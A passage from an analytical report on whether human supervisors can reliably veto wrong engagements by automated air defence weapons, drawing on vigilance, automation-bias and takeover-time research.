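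The newest evidence comes from 17 air traffic controllers tested at work. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) collected 471 usable results from a three-minute reaction test taken before a shift, during a break and afterwards. After the shift, the controllers reacted more slowly and had more lapses (responses that took over half a second). Outright misses stayed rare and did not increase. Drogoul and colleagues infer that tired controllers give up speed to protect accuracy.

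Even before their shifts, the controllers were slower than a comparison group who had been awake for 20 hours. Drogoul and colleagues suspect chronic fatigue. Age could explain some of the difference, since the controllers averaged 42 and the comparison group 23. The test measured the controllers' fatigue separately from their work, so it doesn't show whether they missed anything on their radar screens. Someone supervising a weapon can trade speed for accuracy only if they have seconds to spare.

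### Screeners, radiologists and sentries

Airport baggage screeners look for weapons that passengers almost never carry. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also lets researchers measure how many of the projected threats screeners find. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 screeners at an international airport, some of whom worked their usual 20 minutes while others worked for up to an hour and took a break when they wished. Both groups found the same share of the projected threats, though performance declined somewhat when the bags came quickly.

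Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' own study, by far the largest, covered 360 specialists who read breast X-rays from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers these readers caught did not change over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which for most of them meant over two hours of work. They also sped up from 74 to 55 seconds a case, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Since they still caught the same share of cancers, most of the women they stopped calling back were healthy.

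The readers had apparently become stricter about what they would report, which is the change that laboratory studies find most consistently. This did no measurable harm in England. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, false alarms fell as well, by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell by 5%. Whether a stricter criterion does harm depends on how strict the observer was at the start. It is riskier for a supervisor who already hesitates to overrule a weapon than for a reader who begins by calling back many doubtful cases.

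Screeners and radiologists are in the loop, because they have to decide about every case before they can move on. A supervisor on the loop can go an hour without deciding anything, and the evidence from such jobs is less reassuring. See describes a test of 42 closed-circuit television operators who watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants for suspicious behaviour. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. In another study, 30 ships' officers stood watches in a realistic bridge simulator for eight days, four hours on and eight off. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of every watch than at the start.

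Soldiers on simulated sentry duty show a similar decline in vigilance. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Johnson and McMenemy in which soldiers stood in a mock foxhole for three hours, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and shooting at them with a rifle simulator. Over time, the soldiers took longer to spot the targets, and their mood went from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy advised limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

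The participants were experienced and did something close to their jobs, which answers part of the sceptics' complaint. But See points out that many sentry experiments copy the intervals between signals exactly from Mackworth's clock test. Real sentries, by contrast, commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant.

### Pay, threats and experience

Wartime radar operators missed submarines even though they were by all accounts highly motivated, which suggests that caring about the task may not protect a weapons crew from the decline in vigilance. High stakes also don't make a watch interesting, and drone crews often complain of boredom.

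Experiments with monetary incentives are more encouraging. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) gave people $18 and showed them a stream of photographs for ten minutes. Participants had to press a button for each city but not for the occasional mountain. In one version, every mistaken press cost them 25 cents. These participants were more accurate overall than unpaid participants in an earlier study, but their performance declined just as fast, with sensitivity (d′) falling by about 0.08 a minute.

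In the other version, small mistakes cost nothing, but participants would lose the whole $18 if they pressed the button for one particular mountain, which would appear at an unknown moment. People who had already done the task once showed no measurable decline under this threat, and the result held in three separate groups of 18. Among people new to the task, one group declined and another did not. Esterman and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to how much participants still had to lose. When each error carried a small penalty, that amount shrank as the session ran out, but the single large loss stayed the same size until the mountain appeared.

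This is the most encouraging result in the literature for weapons oversight, because a wrong engagement is also a single high-stakes event. But the session lasted only 12 minutes, and the participants knew that the high-stakes picture would appear before the end. A missile crew on a 12-hour shift does not know whether such an event will occur.

Threats of loss seem to motivate effort better than promises of gain, according to *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains*, which included a ten-minute vigilance task with 30 students in Singapore. Gawron cites a 1975 experiment in which people threatened with electric shock kept watch better than people who were not. In a study that Esterman and colleagues cite, participants' performance declined over two hours, then recovered when the researchers offered a reward. As with Mackworth's telephone call, the extra effort came only when an experimenter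 prompted it. A supervisor may get no such prompt when a weapon misidentifies a jet.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, they argue that attention may have a biological ceiling that neither effort nor training can raise very far. They say that even experienced lifeguards start to decline within five minutes, and that practised meditators also eventually falter on objective tests. They concede that motivation helps a little, that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, and that it is still an open question whether a hard ceiling exists.

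The large effect sizes they cite, often above 0.7 in partial eta squared, show that participants' performance declined consistently, but the declines could all have been very small. When an experiment follows the same people over time, partial eta squared leaves out the differences between them, so these values don't establish that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance, as they claim. The decline was limited among the FAA controllers, who slowed down but hardly missed anything.

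### When errors are rarer than in any experiment

The sceptics are right that laboratory experiments can exaggerate the decline, but the experiments may also understate how often operators miss very rare events. According to Grier et al., signals typically make up 2% to 5% of the events in vigilance experiments. The FAA's controllers had 20 signals an hour. In breast screening, only about 1% of the women had cancer, but a reader must examine at least 5,000 women a year and so sees around 50 cancers, or about one a week. A missile crew may never see a wrong engagement in a career. The best evidence that professionals stay reliable therefore comes from people who see targets regularly, and the prevalence effect gives reason to expect more misses when targets are rarer.

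Actual failures are suggestive but hard to interpret. See cites a 2006 test at Newark airport in which undercover agents got bombs and guns past the screeners in 20 of 22 attempts. Some weapons were taped under clothing or hidden beneath a bandage, so good concealment explains part of the result. In 2012 three protesters broke into a uranium storage site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and set off alarms in the guards' central system, but no one detected the breach for more than two hours. A list of failures leaves out the cases where guards or screeners responded properly, so it cannot give a miss rate.

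Rarity might matter less for weapons than for baggage screening, because a console can sound an alarm whenever the weapon is about to fire. At a quiet battery, the alarm would get almost any supervisor's attention, but it would be the same for a correct engagement as for a wrong one. The supervisor would look at the track but would still have to suspect an error that nobody in the room had ever seen the machine make.

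Most experiments also present events at a steady rate, which an air defence crew cannot count on. The National Academies chapter cites a 1975 experiment in which people switched abruptly from a slow stream of events to a fast one caught considerably fewer signals than people who had been on the fast stream all along. A sudden change doesn't always hurt performance, however, since people who suddenly had to take on a second monitoring task did as well as those who had done both from the start.

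Training could offset some of the effect of rare signals. In several experiments that the same chapter cites, people who had trained with frequent signals did better on later tests than people who had trained with rare ones, even when signals in the tests were rare. This is a reason to use simulators that produce frequent machine errors, although Gawron points out that such training makes the later decline steeper. But these were laboratory sessions, and the benefit could easily fade over months without an error.

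### The missing field study

People become slower and lapse more often late in a long watch, especially at night. This is the laboratory finding that transfers best to trained operators, and controllers, ships' officers and soldiers all show some version of it. The half-hour limit does not transfer as a general rule, since the FAA's controllers held steady for 90 minutes and the breast-screening readers for longer. Laboratory miss rates also cannot be applied directly to a missile battery.

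A version of the NORAD study at a weapons post would help most. Researchers would insert simulated wrong engagements into the live picture of working crews at unpredictable times, perhaps once a month for each crew, and record whether the supervisor stopped them and how quickly. If crews missed about 30% of the errors, 80 trials would estimate that rate to within ten percentage points either way, and 20 crews could complete them in four months. Testing whether the miss rate doubled from 20% early in a watch to 40% late in it would take about twice as many trials.

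Airports already test baggage screeners every day by projecting fake threats onto X-ray images. A similar test would be harder to run on a missile battery, because the researchers would have to make certain that a simulated engagement could never launch a real missile or distract the crew from a real attack. Each test would also remind the crew that the machine makes mistakes. Even monthly tests would be far more frequent than real errors are likely to be, so crews in such a study would probably miss fewer errors than crews who had never seen one.

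## Why is a machine that is nearly always right hard to supervise?

A rested supervisor who is watching the screen can still let a wrong engagement through, either by not checking what the machine is doing (automation complacency) or by checking and then believing the machine anyway (automation bias). Both tend to get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Sleep relieves fatigue, but it does little for a supervisor who has learned over months that checking never turns up a problem.

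### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, comes from industrial process control. It argues that designers distrust human operators, automate whatever they can, and leave the operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Those tasks are mostly noticing that the automatic system has gone wrong and taking over from it. They are the hardest parts of the job, and operators no longer get the practice that the easy parts used to provide.

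Manual skill fades first when an operator only monitors a machine. An experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may be a novice again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Lost skill is less of a worry for a veto, because stopping an engagement may take a single control, but it matters if the crew must then fight off the rest of an attack by hand.

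The loss of knowledge is more serious for a weapons supervisor. Operators can deal with an unfamiliar fault only if they understand the process, and Bainbridge held that they learn this by running it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills. Similarly, an air defence soldier who has only ever supervised a computer identifying tracks may not know how a returning jet usually behaves, as a soldier who had spent years identifying them would.

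Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and half-made decisions that raw readings don't supply. Anyone who has to step in suddenly, without that preparation, acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer makes the decisions. The computer is used because it can weigh more data than a person can, faster and by more exact rules. The supervisor therefore can't verify in real time that it is following those rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She doubted that human judgement, if it wasn't good enough to make the decision, would be good enough to overrule it.

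Bainbridge's argument is too strong for air defence. A supervisor may know something the computer doesn't, such as that four friendly jets are due back at about this time, and can then see that its answer is wrong without being better at the calculation. Bainbridge was also arguing from cases in process plants and on flight decks, and took no measurements herself. Her argument does limit what a supervisor can contribute, because someone who sees only what the computer sees, and has less time to think about it, will rarely have grounds for a veto.

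### Complacency in the laboratory

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Their participants supervised an automated system that sometimes failed, with reliability that stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. Time on watch can't explain the difference, since it increased in both groups. The likelier explanation is that people in the constant group had settled on how much to trust the system, while the others had reason to keep looking.

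When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied. Complacency, at least in this experiment, depended on having other tasks. People with several tasks reasonably gave less attention to the one that seemed not to need it.

A Patriot crew has plenty to do besides supervising the weapon, including handling reports, faults and radio traffic. Giving a quiet crew extra duties to relieve boredom might keep it awake but draw its attention away from the weapon.

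The experiment's participants met failures within a single session, so it doesn't show what happens at a first failure after months of success, which is the case that matters most for a weapon. If people adjust their checking in 20 minutes, they would probably adjust it further over half a year without an error, but this is an extrapolation.

### More automation, harder falls

Complacency, loss of skill and loss of situation awareness are all reasons to expect trouble when automation fails. A meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation on the same task. The degree of automation was higher if the computer did more of a given step or took on later steps, such as choosing and carrying out an action.

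The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. While the machine worked, people and machine together did better with more automation (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, not by how much.

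The effect looked far stronger when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was then −0.90. For weapons, this is the line between a computer that labels a track and one that also proposes or begins an attack. The correlation would be the most important number in this literature if it were reliable, but only two of the six experiments that crossed this line measured performance after a breakdown.

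Results for situation awareness were more mixed. It fell with more automation in five of 11 experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The analysts suggest that people keep a better grasp of a situation when they choose the actions themselves, which is at least plausible.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather build design principles from evidence gathered in complex systems. Their doubt has some force here, because the participants in all but four of the experiments were students. A wrong engagement also differs from a breakdown, which requires someone to take over. A weapon that has mistaken a jet for a missile keeps working normally and gives no sign of failure.

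### Approving and vetoing

Engineers call it management by consent when the operator must approve an action (in the loop) and management by exception when the operator can only veto it (on the loop). *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments in which this difference mattered when one person controlled several drones. Ruff and co-workers compared the two arrangements directly and found that, with up to four drones, operators performed better, trusted the system more and rated their own situation awareness higher under management by consent. Yet Cummings and Mitchell found in 2006 that management by exception could improve performance when operators were scheduling the tasks of several drones.

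These results needn't conflict. Approving every action takes effort, and an operator who can manage it with a few drones may not be able to with many. Even so, Cummings and her co-workers considered the veto arrangement potentially dangerous in military command, where the situation is highly uncertain, because they expected it to make operators more prone to automation bias.

Requiring an operator's approval does not prevent automation bias, though. The same review describes an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators handled four, six or eight armed drones. The computer proposed plans, including which targets to attack, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. The operators got into the habit of accepting the proposals, which were usually right. With more automation, they destroyed more things that were not targets.

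Requiring an operator to approve each proposal stops the weapon from firing when the operator's attention lapses, but it does little about misplaced trust. An operator who has stopped weighing the proposals will press "accept" when approval is required and do nothing when the operator can only veto, so the weapon fires in both cases.

Too many weapons can overwhelm a supervisor even when trust is not the problem. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a simulation in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles, with 13 or 14 people in each condition. The missiles flew themselves, and the supervisors intervened only to plan and redirect. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. The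 simulation tested how well people redirected missiles, not how well they vetoed attacks. A separate 2004 study by Cummings on trust also didn't test vetoing, but it found that people were still likely to approve a computer's recommendations when the system was unreliable.

### Deferring to a random adviser

The most striking recent evidence of deference comes from two simulated drone missions in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemy and four as ally. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could reconsider their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that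 errors could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| First judgement correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their judgement when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Judgement correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or hold when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

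In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. A talking humanoid changed people's judgements in 67.9% of disagreements, and a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box did so in 65.1%. A label on a military console is much more like the text box than the humanoid.

These results don't show that soldiers would give way two-thirds of the time. The task was a memory test designed to leave people unsure, and on average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. Those who kept their answers were initially more confident (about 66%) than those who gave way (about 50%). Participants never learned who had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, it made sense to change their answers. Their mistake was to believe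 the robot was competent without having seen any evidence of it. A weapons crew would have better grounds for trust, because it has usually watched its system get things right for months.

People were also readier to change their minds when they had first judged a target to be an enemy than when they had first judged it an ally, so the robot could dissuade them from firing more easily than it could persuade them to fire. This is mildly reassuring for a case in which a supervisor thinks a track is a friendly jet and the computer classifies it as a missile.

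Holbrook's experiment tested advice rather than a veto. Participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, whereas a supervisor on the loop usually sees the machine's label first and may never form a separate opinion. That order could make deference worse, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

### Is it irrational to stop checking?

Suppose a weapon correctly identifies 999 targets in every 1,000, and its supervisor, judging independently, is right nine times in ten. Over 1,000 engagements, the supervisor will wrongly disagree with the machine about 100 times and rightly disagree about once. When they disagree, the machine is more than 99% likely to be right, so giving way is sensible. Even if shooting down a friendly aircraft is 100 times as bad as a wrong veto, giving way still does slightly less harm on average. This is the problem of rare signals again, and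 a supervisor who always gives way because of it has no effect on what the weapon does.

Better evidence can make a veto worthwhile. A supervisor as accurate as the machine would be right in half of the cases where the two disagree, and vetoing would then clearly be worthwhile if hitting a friend is much the worse mistake. Supervisors can't become that accurate by studying the same radar picture more closely, but they might by calling the air base.

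Checking a machine's decisions takes little working time. If each check takes 30 seconds and one engagement in 1,000 is wrong, a force spends a little over eight hours checking for every wrong engagement it examines. At that rate, checking the 11 ballistic missile engagements that Hawley counted for Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq would have taken under six minutes in total. The larger problems are that checking delays each engagement and draws the supervisor away from other tasks. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they kept making every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

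A force usually has good reason to want the checks done, provided there is time for them. But if the machine makes one error in every 1,000 engagements, about 82% of supervisors would get through 200 engagements without seeing an error, and every check would seem to them to have been wasted. That record wouldn't show that the machine makes no mistakes, because a machine that erred once in every 100 engagements would still have a 13% chance of producing it. A good peacetime record is also weak evidence of how the machine will perform in a war in which damaged aircraft come home with broken transponders. Cutting back on checks is an understandable response to what supervisors have seen, but it is a bad policy for the force, and telling crews to stay sceptical will not change what they see.

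*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. The flight manual tells the pilot to "remain out of the loop" but to "closely monitor" the launch, which is similar to what armed forces ask of a weapons supervisor. Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argues that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security unless the armed forces also design, test and train for the ways people over-rely on the machine.

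The catapult is a poor guide to how much a human can contribute in air defence. The launch computer solves a known physical problem, and the pilot is unlikely to know anything that would change the answer. In air defence, whether a track is a friendly jet can depend on facts that radar can't detect, such as a late change to a flight plan. A supervisor who knows such facts can improve on the machine's decision, but without them should probably not intervene.

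Knowing when to step in is a skill, and reliable automation gives people few chances to practise it. Bainbridge found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the humans who watch them. Simulators are only a partial solution, because they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She therefore wanted operators to practise general strategies for diagnosing faults, and thought it absurd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

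## Is there enough time to understand and stop an engagement?

Even an attentive supervisor who is willing to overrule the machine has to act before the weapon hits. There may be a minute or more if the target is slow, which is probably enough for a well-prepared crew, but only a few seconds if it is fast, so the supervisor's alertness hardly matters. Vigilance makes the most difference when the time available is between these extremes.

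### Distance divided by speed

An object that the radar first detects at 30 km leaves the operator 100 seconds before it arrives if it closes at 300 m/s, roughly the speed of a jet. At 1,500 m/s, closer to the speed of a ballistic missile, it leaves 20 seconds.

The supervisor has less time than that, because the battery has to hit its target at a distance. Suppose it must intercept at 10 km with a missile that takes ten seconds to get there. The slow track reaches that point 67 seconds after detection, so the battery has to fire within 57 seconds. The fast track reaches it after 13 seconds, so the battery has to fire within about three. A supervisor who can abort the missile in flight gains another ten seconds.

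A weapon in automatic mode may also fire well before the last possible moment, to leave time for a second shot.

Friendly aircraft are slower than the fastest missiles, so a supervisor usually has the most time to veto an attack on one. A mistaken target moving at 1,500 m/s is more likely to be a false track, with no real object there, than a friendly aircraft. But a supervisor who mistakes a jet for a missile may also believe that only seconds remain. If a jet first appears at 8 km, from behind a hill, the supervisor really does have less than half a minute.

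### Where the seconds go

The machine uses the first part of the available time to detect the object, track it long enough to classify it, and display the result. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a simulation of cooperating drones and ground vehicles, about 11 seconds passed between the first observation and a candidate target. A missile battery works differently, but a similar delay would use more than half of a 20-second window before the supervisor had anything to object to. Threat reports in the simulation also expire, which limits how long a person can deliberate. Designers can extend the expiry time, but the system may then act on outdated evidence.

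The supervisor then has to look at the right part of the screen, work out what is wrong, perhaps consult someone, and send a stop command that the weapon must receive. A confusing display slows the diagnosis, and *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the NATO-linked air power centre JAPCC, argues that no amount of training can compensate for one. Consultation can take even longer. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get authorisation for every shot, but Hawley notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for that. The same time limit applies to calling an air base to ask about a returning jet.

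A student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), divided air defence into 17 steps that require decisions. The team compared these steps with three timelines: 58.7 minutes for a drone that a long-range radar detects early, 9.72 minutes for a Chinese DF-21D missile, and 1.5 minutes for a hypersonic missile approaching a ship. Split evenly, the shortest timeline allows about five seconds a step. When the team kept people closely involved in the riskiest steps, such as checking whether friendly forces were nearby, the process took longer than the 9.72 minutes available for the DF-21D. The team concluded that responding adequately would probably require tolerating more risk from automation.

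That conclusion depends on how slow they assumed people are. They allowed 3.43 minutes for a fully human step, which is roughly the longest timeline divided by 17, not a measurement of human performance. They leave the timing of human decisions to future work. They also dropped two short-range radars from the study because these left well under a minute to respond, so the study provides little evidence about the posts where time is shortest.

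### Several fair chances make a poor one

Less time makes an operator less likely to complete each of most of the five steps of a veto. As before, the chance of completing the whole veto is the product of the chances for each step. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Step | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Notice | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
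| Understand | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Decide | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Stop the weapon in time | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Successful veto** | **46%** | **13%** | **0.3%** |
| **Successful veto if the first two steps never fail** | **61%** | **20%** | **0.8%** |

With 100 seconds, more than half of wrong engagements go through, even though no single step looks alarming on its own. An operator who always attended and noticed would stop another 15 in every 100. That gain falls to seven with 20 seconds and to fewer than one with five seconds.

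The table probably understates the value of attention because it has understanding as a separate step that takes every supervisor the same amount of time. A supervisor who has followed a track for several minutes already knows much of what a distracted one would have to work out.

### Taking back control of a car

Most measurements of how quickly people resume control come from research on automated driving. MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* reports that people need about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to detect and react to a hazard after a single glance at the road. Taking over the car takes longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, measured from a warning or road event to the driver's first intervention. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds,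 with a mean of 2.72, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

The slowest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, so times from unhurried experiments are longer than a weapons supervisor would need to react.

Average response times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Liang and colleagues note that a few drivers typically take much longer than the rest. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, reported by EE World, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over control when nothing was urgent. Stanton says in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times. If a weapon gives supervisors five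 seconds to intervene because the average supervisor needs three, some will still be too slow to stop it.

Drivers take longer to understand a traffic scene than to grab the wheel. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway. After each clip, they placed the four or six surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. They stopped getting better at placing the cars at clip lengths of about 7 to 12 seconds, but were still getting better at judging speed at 20 seconds.

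In the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness*, drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers who had taken over four seconds before a hazard appeared. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to match those who had never given up control. So a driver can have both hands on the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is around the car several seconds later.

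In 2026 ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, except in time-critical defence. The proposal relies partly on Lu's experiment and describes five seconds as the least time in which human judgement is possible. That is long enough to press a button, but people in Lu's experiment were still improving at both tasks after five seconds. Five seconds might be enough for a supervisor who already knows the situation, but probably not for one who has only just started paying attention.

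### Why a weapons console may be faster or slower

Vetoing an engagement should be faster than taking over a car. A supervisor can often stop a weapon with a single control, whereas a driver has to steer and brake. The supervisor is also supposed to be watching already, while many of the drivers were busy with another task, sometimes on a handheld device. Lu's participants found speed hard to judge by eye, but an air defence console can show it as a number.

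Other differences make it slower. Drivers in these experiments usually receive a warning, and *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates such warnings with 64.7% shorter takeover times. A car can issue a warning when it detects that it has reached its limits. But a weapon's firing alarm is the same for right and wrong engagements, so making it more urgent would not help the supervisor tell them apart. In a driving simulator experiment from *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026), drivers responded faster to emergency-style warnings than to calmer ones, but every warning was given when they really needed to take over.

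An unsure driver can also usually brake safely, but if an unsure supervisor holds fire and the missile is real, people may die. Drivers see the road directly, while a supervisor sees symbols that show the computer's interpretation.

Hawley reads General Vane's "one minute of panic" as a description of Patriot crews scrambling to regain situation awareness. If that takes anything like a minute, 20 seconds is far too little time for a crew that has lost track of events. But the general's phrase was a vivid description of the job rather than a measurement.

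### Aborting in flight, and losing the link

The ability to abort a missile in flight extends the supervisor's decision time most when that time is shortest. In the worked example, it raises the time available against the fast track from 3 seconds to 13. To use the extra 10 seconds, the supervisor has to keep examining the track after launch, when the next one may already need attention. If the engagement was correct, aborting it wastes a missile, and the battery may not have time to fire another.

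Distance alone adds little delay. A command relayed through a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km up, takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and the picture from the weapon takes as long to come back. Losing the link is far more serious, because the operator then has no time to veto, however long the weapon stays in the air. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, argues that states should build autonomous weapons with ways for people to re-enter the loop and override them. Those overrides would work only while the link holds.

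Designers therefore have to choose what a loitering munition does when jamming cuts its link to the supervisor. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can stop it by jamming. If it carries on, it goes from on the loop to off the loop mid-flight, perhaps at a time the enemy chooses. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, and points out that they also remove the human fail-safe. A better display or a more alert supervisor would not restore that fail-safe.

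### Supervising too closely in a mass attack

Suppose 30 drones approach within one minute and a supervisor needs ten seconds to check each. The supervisor can check six. If the weapon has to wait for every check, the other 24 get through.

Hawley calls this being "too closely on-the-loop". The defence fails even though each check was sensible on its own. He thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, despite his doubts about how well people supervise it.

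The same reasoning applies to Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can destroy incoming drones without human approval for each one. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that requiring approval for every intercept in a saturation attack can lead to more deaths than letting the system fire under rules set beforehand. The article gives no casualty figures, but when drones arrive faster than people can check them, requiring approval would let some through, which supports its argument.

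A human on the loop can avoid this bottleneck, because the weapon doesn't need approval for each engagement. The supervisor can let most engagements proceed and check only the tracks most likely to be friendly, such as a slow one approaching from the direction of the home airfield. But the supervisor has to know where to look before the attack starts, so the veto does little to protect a friendly aircraft that returns unannounced in the middle of a mass attack.

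### Twenty seconds a target

Some supervisors have too little time because the engagement itself is fast, and others because their orders rush them. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls these inherent and induced scarcity of time. Its example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, which the magazines +972 and Local Call described based on anonymous sources. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system named Lavender, just to make sure that the target was male. Another account described pressure to approve targets quickly and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases.

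This is weak evidence about vigilance. The reviewers were in the loop, since a bombing needed their approval, and they were overloaded, unlike the supervisor of a quiet missile battery, who has too little to do. Closer attention would not have helped much, because even a perfectly alert reviewer who checks only whether the target is male will approve nearly every man the system has wrongly marked.

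Commanders could also have allowed more time to review each target, which is impossible with an incoming missile. The reports say that automation raised Israel's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Reviewing 100 targets for half an hour each would take 50 hours, which seven people could do in a day. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. That is one every 50 seconds, but ten reviewers on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes for each.

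### When better attention would change nothing

Time alone rules out a veto when even a fully alert and well-informed supervisor could not finish it. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) uses a similar test to decide whether a car can safely hand control to its driver. Adapted to a weapon, a veto is possible only if

(D − d) ÷ v ≥ machine's delay + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to stop

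where D is the distance at which the radar first sees the track, d is its distance at the last moment when a veto still works, and v is its closing speed.

For the 1,500 m/s track, suppose the machine needs three seconds to display it, the supervisor needs half a second to notice the problem, and the stop command takes one second. A supervisor who has been following events and can diagnose the error in two seconds needs 6.5 seconds in total. One who has just looked up and takes ten seconds to diagnose it needs 14.5. If the missile can be aborted in flight, there are about 13 seconds available, so only the attentive supervisor succeeds. If it can't, there are about three seconds and both fail. At 300 m/s, both succeed with at least 40 seconds to spare, provided the inattentive supervisor does look up.

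The time available also depends on when the supervisor starts assessing the situation. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars that alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Nobody waiting for that alert could have responded in time, but a driver watching the road might have seen the car drifting earlier. Similarly, a supervisor who examines tracks before the weapon selects them has more time than one who waits for the firing alarm.

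Ship defence guns leave very little time for a human to intervene. Jones and colleagues give the Phalanx a maximum effective range of 5.48 km, which a Russian Moskit missile would cross in a little over five seconds and a slower Kalibr in about 20. *Warfare* (2026) classes Phalanx as out of the loop because its designers built it for situations where human oversight is often impossible or impractical, though it may permit some. Other radars on the ship may give earlier warning, but once the gun is about to fire at something that fast, an operator can do little more than veto by reflex.

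A crew in that position can still prevent some errors by acting earlier. For instance, it can take the gun out of automatic mode before a friendly helicopter returns, though this protects only aircraft that someone is expecting.

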